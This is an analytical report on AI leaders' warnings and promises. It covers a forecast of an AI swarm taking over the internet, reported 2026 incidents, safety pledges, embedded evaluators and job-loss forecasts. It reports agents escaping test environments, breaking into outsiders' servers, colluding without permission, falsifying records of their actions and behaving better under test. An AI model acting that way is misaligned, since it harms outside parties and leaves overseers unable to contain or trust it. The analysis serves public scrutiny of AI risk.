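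Others objected to the word "entire". Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that the internet's networks and technologies are so varied that a single takeover would be expensive and nearly impossible. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a traditional botnet costs its owner little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and a great deal of computing power, a dependence he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, and a swarm that uses a freely downloadable model still needs somebody to supply the computers.

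Lee's point is a serious problem for the forecast. A swarm that runs in its developer's data centre stops when the developer turns it off, however many outside machines it has broken into. To be persistent, it would have to keep running on computers its developer does not control, and the Hugging Face attack did not show that agents can do this.

Dhamani considers it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Amodei's sentence contains enough to build a definition. The forecast would clearly have come true if, by 12 September 2027, a swarm of agents had done all of the following without anyone directing it to:

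- seized computers across many networks with different owners and different technology;
- held on to them for weeks while governments and companies tried to remove it;
- caused at least $100 billion of damage.

The time and money thresholds are judgement calls, but they fit his words. The 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, far less than "hundreds of billions". A swarm that shut down one cloud provider for a day would not meet this definition, nor would a criminal gang that used agents to run its own botnet. The gang's success would show that AI had the necessary skills, but not that it had escaped anyone's control.

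Success in a sealed test network would also support Amodei. His damage figure is easier to defend than his claim about how far an attack would spread. Several of Sabin's experts take very expensive attacks seriously, but even the most worried don't describe one that takes in the whole internet. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, complained that Amodei had not shown how he got from the concept to reality. That criticism is fair, although publishing a detailed route would also be dangerous.

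### The intrusions of mid-2026

The best evidence about control comes from cases in which developers' own models attacked or misused outsiders' systems.

| Developer | When the public learned of it | Outcome | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | July 2026, days later | Three models broke into three organisations during testing | Anthropic |
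| Meta | Early August 2026 | A model got past another company's security | Meta |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Agents left about 18,000 unauthorised posts on a German programmers' wiki | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI | September 2026 (it happened in May) | Agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages | Outside researchers |

News reports differ on when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. ABC News gives August, while an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles gives July. July must be right, because VentureBeat was already covering the attack that month, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. METR published its investigation on 26 August, which may explain the confusion.

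METR's investigation revealed that roughly 1,200 agents, including those that carried out the attack, had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the group. Agents also falsified part of the record of what they had done, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such records to supervise them.

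*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes a critic who thinks METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. If so, METR might want to make OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, look bad. But OpenAI had the opposite incentive, and its own inquiry also found that the agents had collaborated, delegated tasks and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

These cases count against the claim that developers have today's models under adequate control. The companies meant to test their models without harming anyone, but the models harmed outsiders. Still, none was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. The Anthropic and Meta models also did not have to escape, because their testers had given them internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

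OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just put on sale, was also involved. Testers had reduced the safeguards, so customers were not using the same system. The safeguards around a model may therefore protect the public from such behaviour more than any tendency of the model itself to avoid it. Safeguards are still a form of control, but they work only if nobody removes them and no model learns to get round them.

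The wiki and RubyGems cases suggest that the list is incomplete, and that the number of accidents companies disclose about themselves is a minimum. Outsiders found the wiki posts, and OpenAI acknowledged them only after they became public. Franzen cites a Reuters report that researchers had since identified at least 10 more websites that OpenAI's agents used to communicate without permission. RubyGems became a target two months before anyone outside heard about Hugging Face.

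Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what the company called "a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. The escape shows that containment was still unreliable, although people could still switch the systems off. People are also finding the newest models harder to monitor than earlier ones.

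Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time. The target would be different, but the attack would not require much more skill than the agents have already shown.

### Risk ratings and outside assessments

Developers rate their own models on scales they write themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) explains that this is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Amodei's swarm would need a similar ability, and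 OpenAI reached its view a month before he published the warning.

"Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has". It may mean that the model is extremely capable or that the tests are too easy to show where its abilities end. The rating also describes what a model could do if it tried, not whether it would try. Bilge, who works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has since closed the team responsible for these assessments.

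In an October 2025 report, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might, of its own accord, commit sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not quite negligible. METR reviewed the report and accepted the rating, but doubted parts of the argument for it. The review covered a model that Anthropic has long since surpassed.

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, broadly supports low ratings for the models of that time. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. The report predates the summer's intrusions, so its conclusion about AI systems' abilities may be out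 of date.

Outside graders have been much harsher about the future. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a panel's grades for the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, but no company got better than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI smarter than people. The institute organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so it is not neutral. The grades also rest largely on what companies publish, so a company with a good but secret plan would do badly. Even so, the low grades are consistent with what the companies' leaders have written since. Altman and Brockman would be unlikely to propose a limit on superintelligence if they already had a convincing plan for controlling it.

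### How a low rating and a warning of catastrophe fit together

When a company calls its new model low-risk but warns that AI might cause a catastrophe, it is often talking about different models, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. A risk rating usually covers one product with its safeguards in place, while a warning may be about a future model, an unreleased one or a competitor's.

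Claims about control may also cover different lengths of time. Suppose, for illustration, that today's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the risk triples with each generation. The next four models would have risks of 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7% and 8.1%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over all five would be about 12%. A developer who believed these figures could honestly describe today's risk as very low and still be alarmed about the next few years.

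People may also disagree about what counts as a low risk. An engineer could call a 0.1% risk of catastrophe low because it satisfies the company's rule for releasing a model, while an executive thinking about humanity could call the same risk high. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of it is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths, and no regulator would call an aircraft with that expected death toll safe.

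The statements do conflict when they apply to the same model over the same period and use the same standard. If Anthropic released a model in the summer of 2027 and rated the risk from its agents as low, while Amodei still said that such agents could take over the internet, the company would need to explain which safeguards kept the risk low and how it knew they worked.

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the people who create AI admit they can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. Someone who believes that should not be very confident in a low risk rating, unless the model is too weak to do much harm. A developer can show such weakness without understanding the model, but this argument stops working as models become more capable. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities, it had to rely on the model's alignment and on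 safeguards in that area, and the summer's incidents had raised doubts about both.

### Whether the scenarios are too vague to test

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants. ABC News presents his view as part of a wider complaint among sceptics that warnings of AI attacking society are usually vague hypotheticals. A warning with no date, sequence of events or probability cannot be disproved, because if nothing happens, the person who gave it can say that the danger is still to come.

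Amodei himself used to make a similar objection. In January he complained that pessimists had mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI that is good enough at pursuing goals will tend to seek power and resist correction, even if nobody wanted it to. The more capable it is, the more likely it is to succeed. Amodei replied that training gives real models a mixture of humanlike tendencies, not a single-minded focus on one goal, and that their behaviour is hard to predict from theory. Pessimists answer that companies train models to get results, which pushes them towards single-mindedness over time. The Hugging Face attack gave the pessimists some support, since the agents pursued a score by means that nobody had asked for. By September, Amodei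 was describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective".

A vague warning is hard to check, but its vagueness does not make the event unlikely. AI agents are more likely to cause a disaster of some kind than to cause one by attacking hospitals next March, because the first possibility includes the second. People can also predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. But the beginner knows this from the grandmaster's past games, and nobody has seen people compete with an AI far more capable than they are.

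A better reply to Das is that researchers can test parts of a scenario, such as whether agents leave a test environment, work together without permission, attack outsiders or falsify records. By September 2026 they had seen agents do all of these. They have not seen agents survive a determined attempt to shut them down, which is what would turn a damaging accident into a loss of control.

People can also measure recursive self-improvement. Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT, told ABC News that he gives credence to the fear of AI escaping control, but that there is "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop is feasible. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports a figure published by OpenAI that its agents do about three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. This measures how much work the agents do, not how much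 sooner the next model arrives. If much of the work is routine, or if researchers still have to wait for computing power and experimental results, this extra work might speed up progress only slightly.

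## Safety promises and whether they were kept

If Amodei's forecast about AI swarms turns out to be wrong, he may simply have misjudged the technology. A company that promises to spend money on safety and then doesn't has fewer excuses, since its managers control the budget. A promise is therefore a better test of sincerity than a forecast, provided that it is specific, has a date by which outsiders can judge it, and requires the company to give up something significant to keep it.

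A kept promise is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, because a careless company will also keep a promise that requires little. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, seeing it kept should raise the listener's belief that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice, seeing it kept should raise that belief to 80%.

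A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said while the promise is still in effect. It revises a promise if it announces new terms before it has failed to meet the old ones. Companies tend to describe broken promises as changes of plan, and critics tend to call every revision a broken promise. Other promises are too vague to break, because no conduct would clearly violate them.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

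In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AI researchers need compute, or computing power, for experiments, and the company needs it for its products, so keeping the pledge would leave less for those products.

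OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months later, after both its leaders resigned. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company had never delivered the promised share of computing power. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for the specialised chips that AI experiments run on, although its total use never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety* reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%.

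The pledge's wording was ambiguous. Quartz reported that one of the sources complained OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The pledge also covered only what OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it had promised the team 20, or about 4 in the first ten months if spread evenly over four years. The reported 1–2% falls short even of this lenient reading, unless it is a share of a much larger later total.

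OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment, but it had told reporters that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. In the summer of 2024, Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. This was a different promise, because safety efforts across a company can include filtering abusive requests to a chatbot. OpenAI could therefore keep it without any extra research on superintelligence.

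If the sources are right, OpenAI broke the original pledge. Before the four years were up, the company refused the team's requests for chips and then closed the team. New knowledge about AI would not explain this, because the researchers still wanted the chips.

### The White House commitments

Also in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined later. Some commitments were fairly concrete, such as those to carry out "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Others, such as a commitment to "prioritize research on societal risks", gave no amount or deadline, so a company with one researcher on the subject could say that it had kept its word.

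*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

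Companies lose points for secrecy in these scores, as they do in the Future of Life Institute's grades, though a company with excellent security might reasonably say little about it. Conversely, a company can score well by publishing documents. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to act. OpenAI's first place does not reflect its computing pledge, which was not among the eight commitments.

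The study attributes much of the problem to the design of the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public, and their vague wording made it unclear what a company had to do. More than two years later, outsiders still could not tell how far most companies had carried them out. According to the study, later schemes can do better, and the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse have some of the features it recommends.

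### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which were based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stronger security and safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the system would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety measures. This promise was specific and would be extremely expensive to keep if it ever came into force. It had no date because it depended on when a model reached the next level.

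Anthropic changed the policy several times. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, the company openly made a small revision that eased the security requirement for that level. Security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with special access, from stealing the model.

The largest revision came in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry from those it will take alone. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. In an appendix on competitors, it still promised, broadly, to delay if it believed both that it was ahead of them and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

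Four more revisions followed in less than five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has the same main parts as version 3.0, including the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February rewrite: telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved harder than expected, governments had been slow to regulate, and the safeguards for the highest levels were very hard for one company to achieve without help from the rest of the industry or the state.

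There is no sign that Anthropic trained a model in breach of the pause rule while that rule was in force, so this is a revised promise rather than a broken one. But a company is not really bound by a promise it can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep. Anyone who trusted Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause was relying on a commitment the company could withdraw.

### When a promise should change

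Companies can reasonably argue in their defence that rules written in 2023 for models nobody had yet built were bound to contain mistakes. A developer that learns that a test doesn't detect dangerous abilities should replace it rather than keep it for the sake of consistency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, goes further and argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

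This defence covers Anthropic's first reason better than the other two. The trouble with thresholds is something the company learned about AI. But it was foreseeable in 2023 that competitors might race ahead and governments might do little, and this was much of the reason for wanting a promise to pause. Anthropic can argue that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. That may well be true, but the argument was just as good when Anthropic made the promise.

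GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite of its 2023 policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Anthropic did add outside review of its risk reports. In May 2026, METR reported that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to amend the public text. The 2023 policy had led to no comparable public correction.

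GovAI also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Anthropic no longer promises to stop, but it gives readers better information about itself. Whether that is a gain or a loss for readers depends on whether they believed the promise.

A revision is easier to trust if the company announces it well before the old rule would apply, explains what it has learned, and sometimes makes its rules stricter. Requiring approval from someone outside the company also helps. Anthropic's own board approves changes to its scaling policy, so the May 2025 revision did not need outside approval.

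Companies can also do more than they have promised. After dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A voluntary delay is at least as good evidence of sincerity as one that a policy requires, although outsiders would need to know how much of it was due to safety.

### Embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei made a promise that Anthropic could keep or break within months. He wrote, as quoted by Karpf, that each frontier company should give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and added that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on the same day.

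Evaluators used to see much less. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had 10 business days in which it could run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

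In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why testing only the finished model is not enough. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo hopes to provide embedded evaluators itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about the Hugging Face attack is easy to check against the dates.

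Anthropic acted quickly, announcing on 18 September a partnership with the consulting company Accenture in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch models as they are trained, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access.

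OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Details of three arrangements come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

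| Company and evaluator | Access | Task | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Assess risks and publish the results | Promised as "ongoing" |
| OpenAI, Apollo | Six people working inside the company, under rules that limit what they can see | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Four months |
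| OpenAI, Transluce | Staff working on site | Judge the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |

Anthropic has kept the first part of its promise, since a team has started work. METR's first assessment under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

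That reason is plausible, because competitors would want details of how to speed up AI research. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on them, so readers at least know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's conclusions, as they once had to trust Anthropic's.

OpenAI has not yet given evaluators the "employee level" access that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also finds that the pilot falls short of the promise. He thinks it may satisfy a looser pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but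 not Altman's promise.

By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its access. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could disclose this because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Altman set no deadline for his promise, so OpenAI could still keep it by widening the pilot.

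### Whether pay and hiring will capture the evaluators

Karpf thinks that evaluators without legal backing will end up serving the company they evaluate. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic, Karpf argues, they will depend on the company. If they earn a fifth as much for doing the same work alongside its staff, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

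Gyges adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

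Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR did its September assessment under an unpaid agreement. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a common way to limit people moving between jobs at evaluators and the companies they evaluate.

These conditions meet only part of the objection, because an evaluator whom Anthropic doesn't pay still needs money from someone. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received these sums as unrestricted donations, took nothing directly from AI developers and had done no paid evaluations. But the Anthropic employees' wealth presumably grows when Anthropic does well. Anthropic concedes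 that nobody has settled how to fund such evaluators.

METR has not so far behaved like a captured organisation. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and made clear that Anthropic had cut most of its best evidence in November. METR also reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new weaknesses. But Karpf describes capture as a slow process that works through people's careers, so a few months of independent behaviour cannot rule it out.

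His Enron example also shows the limits of a legal requirement. The law already required companies like Enron to have outside auditors, and Arthur Andersen failed anyway, partly because Enron was such a valuable client. A legal duty to admit evaluators, which Amodei also wants, would stop a developer from throwing them out, but it would not make them independent unless someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

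### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

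OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. It also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

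The three researchers give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replies that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. His work involved other companies, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.

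Both sides may be describing some of the same events. If Korbak told METR more than OpenAI's rules allowed, the company could call that mishandling information while he regarded it as an honest answer to an investigator. The important question is whether the rules were reasonable, which outsiders can't judge without the specifics. Wang's case seems separate, since neither her account nor OpenAI's mentions METR.

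In their letter of 8 October, the three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply cutting outside auditors' access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four organisations it chose in November. The fear about auditors' access looks more justified after Apollo's complaint, although nothing shows that the dismissals caused the limits on access.

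The letter also warned that current employees had become afraid to speak. The public learned what happened to the 2023 computing pledge because people who knew the team talked to reporters. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing an employee after he dealt with METR, colleagues who saw it happen have a reason to tell the next evaluator less.

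## Forecasts of job losses and the labour market so far

Outsiders can check a forecast about jobs without access to a developer's models, because governments count jobs every month. But the counts don't record why a job disappeared, so it is easier to refute a forecast of mass unemployment than to show that AI has displaced a particular group of people.

### What the leaders forecast

In the best-known forecast, Amodei told VandeHei and Allen in a May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Other leaders' forecasts differ in scope and timeframe.

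| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI can do the work of a mid-level engineer, which eventually reduces the need for human ones | "Probably" 2025 for the ability, no date for the jobs |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Altman | Before May 2026 | AI eliminates more entry-level white-collar jobs than it actually had by May 2026 | May 2026 |
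| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Huang | Repeatedly | AI creates as many jobs as it displaces | None |

Amodei repeated his forecast in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he again gave the period as one to five years. In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still placed the danger within the next five years. Counting from those dates would move the deadline to 2031. The fair deadline is the original one, May 2030, because a forecast can never fail if its deadline moves whenever someone repeats it.

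Suleyman's forecast is about tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", and as saying that AI would fully automate most of what lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer within 12 to 18 months. The second claim is much bolder, because it is about what AI will actually be doing rather than what it will be able to do. Fortune (2026) covered the interview on 13 February, and the dates in the table are counted from then.

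Jason Furman, an economist who used to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about 10 people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The council had roughly 35 staff in his time. Furman was describing what AI can do and did not propose dismissing anyone. He also considers meetings, testimony and persuading politicians much harder to automate than analysis and writing.

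Huang is the most dismissive. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "People talk about AI reducing jobs -- complete nonsense." Taken literally, this would be false if AI had reduced employment in even one occupation. His more careful claim about the net effect is that AI creates as many jobs as it displaces, but he has set no date for judging it.

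### What 10 to 20% unemployment would mean

The US labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is about 170 million people. In November 2026, 6.9 million, or 4.0%, were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Amodei's range of 10% to 20% would mean 17 million to 34 million unemployed, about 10 million to 27 million more than in November 2026. Unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, so the low end of his range would match the worst of that crisis.

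For the unemployment rate to rise from 4% to 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month from now.

Either part of Amodei's forecast could come true without the other. If AI eliminated half of entry-level white-collar jobs and nobody who lost one found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs today for unemployment to reach 10%, and about 54 million, nearly a third of the labour force, for it to reach 20%. "Entry-level" has no standard definition, but hardly anyone would define it that broadly, so the 20% at the top of his range implies heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

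Conversely, half of these jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%, because some people would take other work and others would stop looking. The official rate generally counts people without jobs only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that unemployment fell in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Even if all of those people still wanted jobs and were counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%, far below 10%.

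Weak job growth is not necessarily caused by AI. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

### The retreats of 2026

In May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to CTV News. He said his "intuitions were just off" but did not say how many job losses he had expected. According to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*, he thought he and his executives had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work.

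Amodei has also misjudged how quickly other businesses take up AI. According to Kahn, Amodei projected that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. That seems to have been true at Anthropic, but at other software companies AI wrote between 25% and 40%.

At about the same time as Altman's admission, Huang attacked executives who blamed AI for layoffs. He called their story "too lazy" and asked how companies could have laid people off because of AI two years ago if it became useful only six months ago. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Both men profit from AI, but their point about timing is a good one. If AI became useful only at the end of 2025, though, the earlier employment figures often cited as reassurance are poor evidence that it is harmless.

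Amodei's tone changed twice. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total demand for the inputs rises. For example, a partner at the accounting firm EY told Kahn that AI agents made it profitable for EY to do tax work for medium-sized companies that could not afford its old prices. The firm says it gained access to a $6 billion market without dismissing anyone.

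Amodei's remark is compatible with enormous job losses, although many journalists took it as a softening. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much. If customers buy only three times as much, seven in ten jobs disappear. Demand for software may well grow tenfold, but demand for tax returns is unlikely to.

In June he was gloomier again, and said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), from the same month, treats AI as a possible general substitute for human labour and proposes government responses. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had already repeated the warning at a Vatican conference in the week of Altman's admission, calling displacement "at very large scale" a real possibility, according to Axios. Olah gave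 no date or number, so his warning is much harder to test than Amodei's.

The softer statements came as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which may have influenced them. But Altman's admission also fits the data.

### What Anthropic's own economists expect

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company's researchers "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment in June was 4.2%. It had not risen faster among people in jobs with many tasks that customers use Claude to automate than among those in less exposed jobs. McCrory also pointed out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue has all its tasks handled by Claude.

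Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei. It contradicts anyone who thinks mass displacement is already happening, but Amodei's deadline is almost four years after McCrory's essay. McCrory and Amodei disagree more clearly about timing. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. If he is right, everything Amodei warned of would have to happen in the 34 months between then and Amodei's deadline.

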